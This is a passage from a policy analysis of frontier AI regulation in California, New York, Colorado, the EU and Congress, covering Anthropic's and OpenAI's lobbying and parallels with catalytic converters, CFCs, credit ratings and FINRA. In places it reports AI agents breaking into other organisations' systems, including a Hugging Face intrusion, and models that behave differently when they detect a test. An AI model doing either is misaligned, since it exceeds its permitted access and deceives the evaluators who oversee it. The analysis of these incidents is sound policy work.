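| Patchwork | New York, Connecticut, Congress | Hochul copied most of SB 53; Connecticut's governor signed; Congress twice refused a ban on state laws | SB 53 offered Hochul lighter duties and little political risk |
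| China | SB 1047, RAISE Act | One veto and one weaker law | Both governors had other objections to the duties |
| Start-ups and open models | SB 1047, EU talks in 2023 | A cost floor for fine-tuning in California; partial exemptions for open models in the EU | The California draft had a real flaw; France and Germany had companies to protect |
| Immature science | SB 1047 | A veto, an expert group, then SB 53 | Newsom wanted lighter duties |
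| Compliance cost | Colorado, EU high-risk rules | Delays in both, then replacement in Colorado | Long waits before the start date, and late standards in the EU |
| Existing law is enough | Colorado | The state dropped its separate duty to prevent discrimination and let some bodies reuse other procedures | Employers and lenders were well organised, and the sponsor had already offered to drop the duty |

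Opponents did best when they complained about a particular clause. Wiener addressed one such complaint by adding a cost floor for fine-tuning, and a general dislike of regulation would not explain such a specific change. Even exaggerated warnings about jail may have helped remove SB 1047's perjury penalty.

The China argument had no comparable effect on the text of either bill. If anything, Hochul's removal of the distillation rule favoured Chinese developers. The argument may still have made both governors more nervous about strict rules, but nobody can tell from the drafts.

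The patchwork argument worked as a reason to copy another state's law but failed as a reason to have no state laws. Lobbyists seem to have noticed, since PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* (2026) reports that they have begun to ask for consistent state laws instead of trying to prevent them. OpenAI calls its version "reverse federalism", in which states agree on a common safety standard.

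### The supporters' arguments

| Argument | Where supporters used it | What followed | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State authority | Congress, 2025 and 2026 | Two bans on state laws failed; Trahan proposed a federal floor | The budget procedure suited the first ban badly; Democrats won the midterms |
| Child protection | Utah, Rhode Island, California, Congress | Rhode Island passed chatbot safeguards; Utah's bill died; Newsom rejected a chatbot bill; federal proposals spared child-safety laws | Party pressure in Utah; narrow chatbot rules cost frontier developers little |
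| Actual incidents | California and Brussels, 2026 | Newsom signed two audit bills; the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | One audit bill dated from 2025; the Commission's new powers began that August anyway |
| Modest cost | SB 53 | Newsom signed | The bill required much less, and federal policy had changed |
| Companies already claim to do this | SB 53, EU rules for general-purpose models | Newsom signed; the EU kept its dates | The rules covered few companies, and the EU's Code was ready |

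The last two arguments succeeded partly because sponsors made them true. Wiener had removed the parts of SB 53 that would have cost more, so he could say that it cost little. The bill required little that companies weren't already doing, which let Anthropic say that it formalised existing practice. Relying on these arguments makes a bill easier to pass, but the resulting law changes less.

Child protection is popular in both parties, but Fiefia's Utah bill, which combined it with duties on frontier developers, still failed. Child protection has been more reliable as a reason to exempt some state laws from preemption. The White House's framework and the FRONTIER Act would both leave states free to protect children while displacing other state laws. Such an exemption does little for supporters of frontier rules unless it also covers those rules.

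The incidents of 2026 gave supporters of regulation concrete examples of the dangers, which opponents could call hypothetical in 2024. It is hard to measure how much the incidents themselves helped, because the public was already turning against AI for other reasons, including data centres and jobs. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the industry-backed American Innovators Network, told Politico that lawmakers became more attracted to regulation as the polling grew more negative, PYMNTS reported. His group has opposed such laws, so he has little reason to exaggerate their appeal.

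### Persuasion, money, access and veto power

In California and New York, opponents of frontier AI bills lost in the legislature and then got most of what they wanted from the governor. PYMNTS describes governors as the industry's backstop and also cites Virginia's Glenn Youngkin, who vetoed a bill on high-risk AI. In Congress, the industry's allies could not get the majorities they needed to ban state AI laws.

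This explains where opponents focused their effort, but not why a governor agreed with them. The contrast between Utah and Connecticut suggests that power over decision-makers can matter more than the quality of the argument.

Threats can lose their force. PYMNTS reported that Trump's executive order against state laws discouraged legislators at first, but that they came to regard it as ineffective because the Justice Department did not bring the lawsuits it had threatened. The department did join xAI's case in Colorado. Leading the Future had a similar problem in Utah, where Fiefia defeated the incumbent it supported.

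Dates can rule out some explanations involving money and pressure. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before the super PAC Leading the Future existed, so fear of it cannot explain his veto. Hochul copied SB 53 after the super PAC was formed, so fear of it may have influenced her, but the timing cannot show how much it mattered compared with her other reasons.

Access is harder to separate from persuasion, because a private meeting provides both. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Companies can then make technical claims that nobody else in the room can answer. This advantage has some limits, since the EU's Code of Practice kept external evaluation even though developers had better access to its drafters than most other participants did.

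### What five fights can support

Six factors might explain the outcome of each fight: the strength of the duties, the views of the governor or other gatekeeper, the money spent, the industry's unity, the number of companies affected and the time before the law took effect. Even if each factor were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and five fights can cover at most five. The fights were also not independent. New York copied California, the same donors were active in several places, and Colorado's legislators knew that Europe was delaying its own rules.

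The comparison also starts too late to capture agenda-setting, which Wei and colleagues' experts considered the most common method. Agenda-setting happens before anyone writes a bill. If companies persuaded a legislator in another state not to propose audits, there was no vote, veto or amendment to compare.

A few cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for establishing them. Opponents blocked SB 1047 even though Musk endorsed it, so they do not need a united industry to block a bill. Connecticut passed a state law despite the patchwork argument, so that argument is not always enough to stop one. Colorado's law was not secure even after the governor signed it.

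Lessons about what worked are less certain. SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, while Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk rules did not. The two that took effect on time required less new work from fewer companies, and SB 53 also had a much shorter gap between passage and start date than Colorado's act. Any of these differences could explain the outcomes. A broad law that started quickly, or a strict frontier law with a long gap before it started, would help show which differences mattered.

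## Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of regulation

Anthropic's support made it easier for Newsom to sign SB 53, and by late 2026 OpenAI was also asking for mandatory rules. Legislators who want stricter laws need to know whether either company would support a bill that hurt its own interests.

### OpenAI before the breach

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He also recommended safety standards and independent audits. No American law has gone that far since, and OpenAI soon stopped asking for a licensing agency. The company later endorsed three Senate bills, one of which would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis and the job of setting standards and guidelines, according to Li. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

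Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the Trump administration that developers would voluntarily let the institute review their models, and in return the government could protect them from liability and from state laws on frontier model security. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership, nearly the reverse of what he had proposed in 2023.

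Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had testified for SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. The report is plausible because SB 3444 offered much the same exchange of disclosure for protection that OpenAI had proposed a year earlier. OpenAI also supported SB 315, a separate Illinois law that requires independent audits.

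In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a national framework built on the state laws, with a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's successor. Semafor reported that Altman promoted it on Capitol Hill the day after Trump signed an order suggesting that developers give the government their newest models for review 30 days before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned that preemption could take effect long before the federal system worked. The blueprint also relied on tests that did not exist yet and that CAISI would develop with the companies it would evaluate.

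### What the Hugging Face breach changed

Two articles by Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, show the company's policy before and after the intrusion at Hugging Face became public. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) set out the policy in detail on 15 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) updated the policy on 9 September.

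| | 15 July | August and September |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | States should copy one another and avoid "policy creep" | States should "raise the bar" until Congress acts; OpenAI endorsed four more California bills |
| Audits | Favoured | Favoured, with support for parts of the FRONTIER Act |
| Models still in training or testing | No specific duty proposed | Developers should have to monitor them for dangerous behaviour |
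| Organisations that a model breaks into | Not mentioned | Developers should have to notify them promptly in writing |
| Slowing down development | Not mentioned | Companies and governments need shared standards for when to slow or stop |

OpenAI had already accepted audits and incident reports in July, so the breach did not turn it from an opponent of regulation into a supporter. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described the company's support for parts of the FRONTIER Act as its first backing for a federal audit mandate. Two months earlier, however, Lehane had listed audits among the federal requirements he wanted, without endorsing a bill. The new demands concern what happens inside a company before it releases a model, and the duty to notify victims fits Hugging Face's situation almost exactly.

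Lehane attributed the change to a jump in what models could do. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also linked the change to agents going rogue. Electoral politics may have mattered too. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August to release after the midterms, which it expected to make Washington less friendly.

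Two of the California bills OpenAI endorsed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditors. The legislature had already passed both, so OpenAI took no risk to help them pass. Its endorsement could still have helped persuade Newsom, who signed both. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but OpenAI lobbied against that bill in 2025, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

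In Congress, the breach drew attention to bills that were mostly already in progress. On the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release. The FRONTIER Act followed two days later, as did a bipartisan bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Obernolte said in the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* that the FRONTIER Act had been "a long time in the making".

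Some companies drew the opposite lesson. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hugging Face contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model. Nvidia cited this as evidence that defenders need open tools, and launched an alliance with Microsoft, Hugging Face and others to build them. More than 20 companies, including Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, signed a letter that month urging the administration to preserve access to open models.

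### Anthropic's move beyond transparency

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for disclosure. Its policy head, Jack Clark, criticised the RAISE Act, but unlike OpenAI, the company opposed the 2025 proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal transparency standard instead.

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions could. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's 2026 framework would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

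Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on developers to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of development together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. This was a large change from Anthropic's position on SB 1047.

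His next essay, published on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that these would let officials block a model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its release. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when training started, not just when the model was ready to sell. These powers go beyond SB 1047, which prohibited some releases but let developers keep training.

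### Two plans in one day

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own plan for limits on development. The table compares the companies' latest stated positions on each subject.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter state laws once Congress acts | Left open in September | Mostly allowed, above a federal minimum |
| Liability | Sought protection in 2025 | Existing liability stays, even for companies that follow the rules |
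| Limits on development | Capability thresholds that developers may cross only with adequate safeguards | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve the next one |
| Who enforces the limits | Left open | A government agency |
| Open models | Covered only if they are at the frontier | Safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed |

The plans differ most clearly on enforcement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce its limits or what governments would do. Lehane had said in September that voluntary commitments were not enough, so OpenAI had either left this out or backed away from his position.

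OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this on 22 November without naming a first limit or a starting date, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published because it calculated them with internal code. A law could not rely on such a measure until someone independent could calculate it.

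Altman and Brockman argued, with good reason, that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September hurt it competitively, and that it did not know when it paused whether other developers had comparable standards. But Brockman was also a main donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC that had campaigned against Bores.

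### The charge of capture through fear

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53's revenue threshold exempted them from its main requirements. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam said that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out.

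Amodei has the better argument on coverage. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models has no duties under SB 53, and his November principles apply only to developers at or near the frontier. Start-ups might pay somewhat more for the models they use, but they would not face audits.

Developers trying to catch up with the leaders have more reason to worry, because the largely fixed costs of evaluators, security and monitoring would burden them more. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, made this point to Quiroz-Gutierrez about OpenAI's requests in California, though he added that the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs.

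Anthropic's preference for capability thresholds could widen the problem. It expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, so it wants lawmakers to stop using compute as the test. This makes sense for safety, because a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous however little compute it took to train. But the law would then gradually cover smaller developers, unless it kept a revenue test and accepted the risk from those it exempted.

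Anthropic's positions on China and open models also match its commercial interests. The company wants to restrict China's access to chips, respond to distillation by rivals, and test capable open models for safety, but it does not want a general ban on open models. Chinese open models are a cheap alternative to Claude, and Lau and colleagues report that small businesses use them for this reason. There is also a security argument for each policy, so it is impossible to tell from them which motive matters more.

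The waiting period would mainly slow the leading companies, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out competitors. A developer whose new model did not advance the frontier could start using it for research immediately and might catch up. Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the rule. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

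Investors did not treat the delay as a major sacrifice. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single day's price is weak evidence, especially since the essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from others. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

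Sacks's claim that Anthropic trades on fear became harder to defend after the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Those incidents do not weaken Le Pogam's separate objection that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures before they block a model, but this only partly meets the objection, since an agency can follow its procedures and still favour the companies it knows best.

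### The charge of asking for too little

Some safety advocates make the opposite complaint, that a company dependent on investors will only propose rules it can accept, and that laws such as SB 53 are too weak to change much. Anthropic's record up to 2025 supports this view. The company made its support for SB 1047 conditional on lighter duties, and SB 53 mostly required what it was already doing. Even the 2026 framework would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident, the same as California, while New York allows only 72 hours.

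The complaint is weaker against the November principles. Anthropic could lose a whole generation of models if a power to stop training were used against it, and the company also wants to remain liable for harm caused by its own carelessness. Critics who want a general pause will not be satisfied. Amodei still rejects one as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

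A company risks little, however, by proposing a rule that no legislature is about to adopt. Both companies have so far endorsed bills that were already mild or had already passed the legislature. Sponsors can therefore expect help getting such a bill signed, but there is no example yet of either company defending an expensive clause that other developers were fighting to remove. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The companies' help is most dependable for a federal law limited to those subjects.

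### Promises in place of law

Anthropic dropped its best-known voluntary promise after less than three years. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. A new version, dated 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Under that version, Anthropic would consider holding back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, and it promised safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

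Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also pointed out that governments had not adopted the rules it had hoped its own policy would encourage. This reasoning is plausible, but it makes a promise to pause worthless in a close race, when the public would need it most. Anthropic had itself warned California's legislature about this competitive pressure in 2025. Within months it withdrew a central safety promise, and SB 53 could not prevent this because it sets no standard for how strong a framework must be.

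Nine months later Anthropic delayed training even though no pledge required it to anymore. The company now requires a 14-day wait before a frontier model may work on its successors, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to require. Anthropic can change or abandon this wait at will.

The evaluator commitments have given outsiders more information. Anthropic made the first in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic then let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of help from AI. Regulators would otherwise have had to take Anthropic's word for this. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and no law requires it to do so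 again.

Amodei believes that good practices spread without law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits this "Race to the Top", but the abandoned pause pledge does not, because competition led Anthropic to lower its standards towards those of its rivals.

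The White House accord of 29 September extended some of these promises to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* says that the accord emphasises self-regulation within a four-layer oversight framework. Amodei credits it with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman has cited it as a reason for developers to discuss common limits. The accord therefore gives the companies a reason to negotiate and gives the public promises to hold them to. But it sets no penalty for signatories that ignore it, whereas SB 53 lets California fine developers that break their own frameworks.

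Anthropic says it will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety measures in January. It will make that decision itself, but under the law Amodei has proposed, an agency could overrule it.

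## What other industries show about rules that last

Anthropic and OpenAI can drop their voluntary promises, and legislators can repeal a law that no organised group depends on, as they did in Colorado. One proposed remedy is for safety-focused firms to build the tests, audits and monitoring tools that regulation needs. These firms include both developers that back binding rules and independent companies that sell such services. They would then lose money and jobs if the rules disappeared. Companies in several older industries have had a similar stake in regulation, but it has not always protected the public.

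### How a law acquires defenders

A law can create groups that benefit from it and later defend it, a process called policy feedback. Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), the standard account, argues that policies change politics by giving people resources and incentives, and by shaping how they understand public life. Social Security gave older Americans an income to protect, and they became the country's most politically active age group.

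Safety laws are harder to sustain because they make everyone only slightly safer and few people notice. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) explain in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that the direct beneficiaries of such laws rarely organise, since each has too little at stake. These laws can still last if they change the institutions involved. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it also abolished the agency that had protected them from competition. Otherwise, they usually last because they bring service providers enough income that the providers fight to keep it. The proposal for AI relies on service providers.

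*Policy Persistence*, by Coate and Morris, uses an economic model to show why support for a policy might grow over time. People who benefit from the policy make decisions that depend on it, such as training for a job it created, and then value it more than they did at the start. But the same process can preserve a bad policy, even when replacing it would help some people and hurt nobody.

Benefits also have to arrive quickly. The original Social Security law collected taxes from 1937 but would not have paid pensions until 1942. It was losing popularity to a rival programme that paid immediately, so in 1939 Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940. A law can lose support even after a good start. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed loopholes for the general benefit but did nothing to protect the tax code from later lobbying, and the loopholes returned.

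### The timing problem

Governments can regulate a new industry most easily when they know least about it. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes this as a race. Officials learn what harm a technology does mainly by watching people use it, but wider use also makes the industry richer and politically stronger. By the time officials know which rule they want, companies may be able to block it.

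Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency early, since legislatures often struggle to pass laws that rein agencies in. He asks how finance might look if Congress had created the consumer protection bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s. Another option is to keep the industry politically divided, for example by separating the companies with the most money from those that employ many people and make popular products. Rival firms would then lobby against one another and reveal what they know about the technology. A profitable safety business could divide the AI industry in a similar way.

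The argument is theoretical, and the 2026 elections complicate it. Callander counts both money and public sympathy as sources of an industry's power. AI companies had far more to spend in 2026 than in 2023, but voters liked their products less. He also warns that early entrants lobby for standards that favour their own technology. A safety firm could do the same, since once its own test was written into law, it would profit from keeping better tests out.

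### Catalytic converters

A catalytic converter turns pollutants in a car's exhaust into less harmful gases. Chemical companies already made catalysts for mining machinery when they began trying to enter the car market. The account of their history with the carmakers comes mostly from *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation.

In 1963 California's legislature required exhaust controls on new cars within a year of the state certifying that practical, affordable devices existed. The carmakers said in March 1964 that they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from independent companies. Two months later the carmakers announced that they could equip the 1966 models after all, using their own devices, which were not converters. The independent companies had helped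 bring the controls forward by a year, but they made no sales.

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress demanded cuts in car emissions of about 90 per cent, which no car on sale could achieve. Gerard and Lave's *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) uses "technology forcing" to mean setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Ford told Congress that the cuts could force the company to stop making cars after 1 January 1975, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

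At hearings in 1972, the carmakers said that no suitable technology was ready for mass production. Engelhard, which was developing a converter with Ford, publicly disagreed. Its device had lasted 25,000 miles, and later that year it lasted the required 50,000. Ford objected that Engelhard had tested it with lead-free petrol, which drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. This was a serious objection because lead ruins catalysts, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) solved the problem in 1974 by requiring unleaded petrol for new cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes. Engelhard also claimed that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier to punish it for speaking out, though Chrysler said the reasons were economic.

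In 1972 the EPA refused to postpone the standards, but it gave the carmakers another year in 1973 after a court told it to reconsider. Its interim limits were still strict enough to encourage the use of catalytic converters. Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the limits at the 1974 level. General Motors, which by one estimate had spent $215 million on converters, testified that the converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their cost. Congress kept the interim limits. General Motors fitted converters to all its 1975 models, and one of its divisions had made 10 million by July 1976 (The Henry Ford's *10 Millionth Catalytic Converter Built by AC Spark Plug Division*).

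These early converters did not remove nitrogen oxides. Volvo, Engelhard and the German supplier Bosch developed one that did. California's regulator announced the new converter's test results in June 1976, while Congress was debating whether to weaken the standards. The table gives the figures in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Limit in the 1970 act | Volvo's result, 1976 | Limit after Congress amended the act in 1977 |
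|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 from 1975 | 0.20 | 0.41 from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 from 1975 | 2.8 | 3.4 by 1982 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 from 1976 | 0.17 | 1.0 from 1981 |

Congress therefore allowed two and a half times as much nitrogen oxide as it had first planned, even though a car on the road had already met the original limit. Carmakers had some reason to doubt the system, since Volvo had shown it working only with a four-cylinder engine. Dexter thinks Congress might well have weakened the standards if foreign carmakers had not proved that the technology worked. Volvo wanted to prove it because rising costs in Sweden were hurting its American sales and it hoped to compete on technology.

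The basic technology existed before the law, but carmakers did not mass-produce it until the law required cleaner cars. For commercial reasons, Engelhard produced evidence that its customers would have preferred to keep quiet. The evidence counted because officials held public hearings and could check the claims. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how those hearings created knowledge for regulators, carmakers and their suppliers.

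### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont made the product that regulators wanted to restrict, so its position was closer to Anthropic's or OpenAI's than to an auditor's. It produced about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

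DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research and warned that 200,000 American jobs were at risk. Consumer companies began abandoning CFC aerosols in 1975, and federal agencies then moved to ban most of these aerosols.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) says that by the late 1970s DuPont had identified several substitutes for CFCs, but they were either toxic or too expensive to compete. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a trade association to fight them. DuPont then stopped funding research on substitutes. *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace, says the company knew that the Reagan administration would not press it to act. Scientists had also lowered their estimates of ozone loss, which gave DuPont a better excuse than Greenpeace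 acknowledges.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for a treaty to limit emissions. The company said that neither the market nor regulation had given companies a reason to commercialise substitutes, and that doing so would take about five years.

The company also stood to profit. CFCs had become a poor business with too many factories. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could make them, but customers would pay such prices only if governments restricted CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

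DuPont still wanted the transition to take 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was pushing for ten. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required countries to halve production by about the end of the century. In early March 1988 its chairman said that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over populated areas, the company called for a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. By 1991 it was encouraging the EPA to speed up.

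But DuPont opposed rules that threatened its new products. It planned to replace up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do. When environmental groups called for a ban on many HCFCs, the company told Congress that they were indispensable. Congress restricted them anyway. Meanwhile, electronics manufacturers had started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or had stopped cleaning them, so they no longer needed CFCs or HCFCs for this work.

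The Protocol has ended 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). DuPont's interests were only part of the reason, since the ozone hole frightened the public and the company expected strict American rules without a treaty. Falkner (2005) argues that governments cannot take all the credit either, because companies decide which technologies to develop. As with converters, the alternatives existed in laboratories before the rules, but companies did not sell them widely until governments acted.

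### Volvo's seat belt

A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Britain required carmakers to fit belts from 1965 but did not require drivers to wear them until 1983. These dates come from *Ada Lovelace*, a Computer Weekly article about a 2025 report on AI auditing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

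Volvo helped the seat belt spread by giving up its patent rights, which also made later seat belt laws cheap to follow. It still gained a reputation for safety, but it gave up the income that would have made it lobby for those laws. A free AI safety tool might have the same effect. Developers would adopt it more readily, but nobody would lose much money if a legislature dropped the rule requiring it.

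The institute's counterexample is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Independent researchers helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust from the cars as they were driven.

### When the checker works for the company

The US rules that relied on credit ratings had everything that policy feedback theory predicts will make a rule last. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, based some of its rules on ratings from agencies it recognised. Banks and investment funds needed highly rated bonds to comply, so the agencies had guaranteed demand. But by then the companies issuing the bonds were paying for the ratings, and an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try another agency.

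The agencies therefore competed to please the companies they were judging. The federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. After the crash, Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The Senate also voted to have a board assign agencies to issuers, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. Issuers still choose and pay for most ratings.

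Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when inspectors work for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers certify designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do all the work. Boeing staff approved much of the MAX. The plane's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, which regulators might have required if they had received a full account of MCAS. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. By then two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people.

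Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of these employees in 2020 but did not end the arrangement. Privately supplied oversight can last a long time even when it works badly. This system and issuer-paid ratings each survived a disaster because replacing them would have been expensive and many companies depended on them.

### FINRA's mixed record

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the industry, regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires brokers to join, so they cannot choose a more lenient regulator instead. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them from the business. The SEC must approve FINRA's major rules, can reverse minor ones and hears appeals against its penalties.

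In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes a similar body for AI. He puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's. The model has clearly lasted, as the SEC has supervised markets through such organisations since 1934.

FINRA's performance is less impressive. In 1994 a scandal revealed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange had kept their profit margins wide by avoiding certain prices. The SEC made FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to supervise the dealers, add public members to its board. FINRA later missed Bernie Madoff's enormous fraud at one of its member firms, and afterwards set up an office for whistleblowers. Critics still complain about FINRA's secrecy and its freedom to spend the fines it collects.

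Thomas points out that the SEC has repeatedly judged that the system's benefits outweigh its weaknesses. The SEC has a stake in that judgment, since it would have to do FINRA's work if FINRA closed. But FINRA has two protections that the rating agencies lacked. Its members cannot take their business elsewhere, and a public agency can overrule it.

### Which conditions hold for AI

In the successful cases, unlike the failures, a regulator or independent scientists could measure the harm, and government did not rely on the regulated company's word. Binding rules also created demand for the safer product, but guaranteed demand is not enough by itself, because the rating agencies had it too.

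| Condition | Converters and CFCs | Ratings and the 737 MAX | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules create demand | Yes | Yes | In part: Illinois requires audits, while California and New York mainly require disclosure |
| Outsiders can measure the harm | Yes | Mostly after the disaster | Rarely |
| Government checks for itself | Yes | Too little | In part: Europe is building its own test facilities |
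| Competition rewards safety | Yes, once the rules were strict | No; it rewarded leniency or speed | Mostly no |

The biggest difference between AI and the successful cases is that AI's harm is harder to measure. A laboratory can weigh the pollution from a car and another can repeat the test, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Experience also reveals little about the risk of rare events. If AI carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year (an invented figure), the chance of five years without one would still be 95 per cent. A developer could therefore hire a lenient evaluator for years without anyone noticing the difference. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, though possibly without anyone having planned it.

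Outsiders can check narrower facts, such as whether someone has stolen a model's weights, whether an agent has left its test environment or whether a developer reported an incident on time. Companies that sell security and monitoring could use such checks to show that their products work, much as Engelhard did by running its converter for 50,000 miles. A firm that sells an opinion that a model is safe enough is more like a rating agency.

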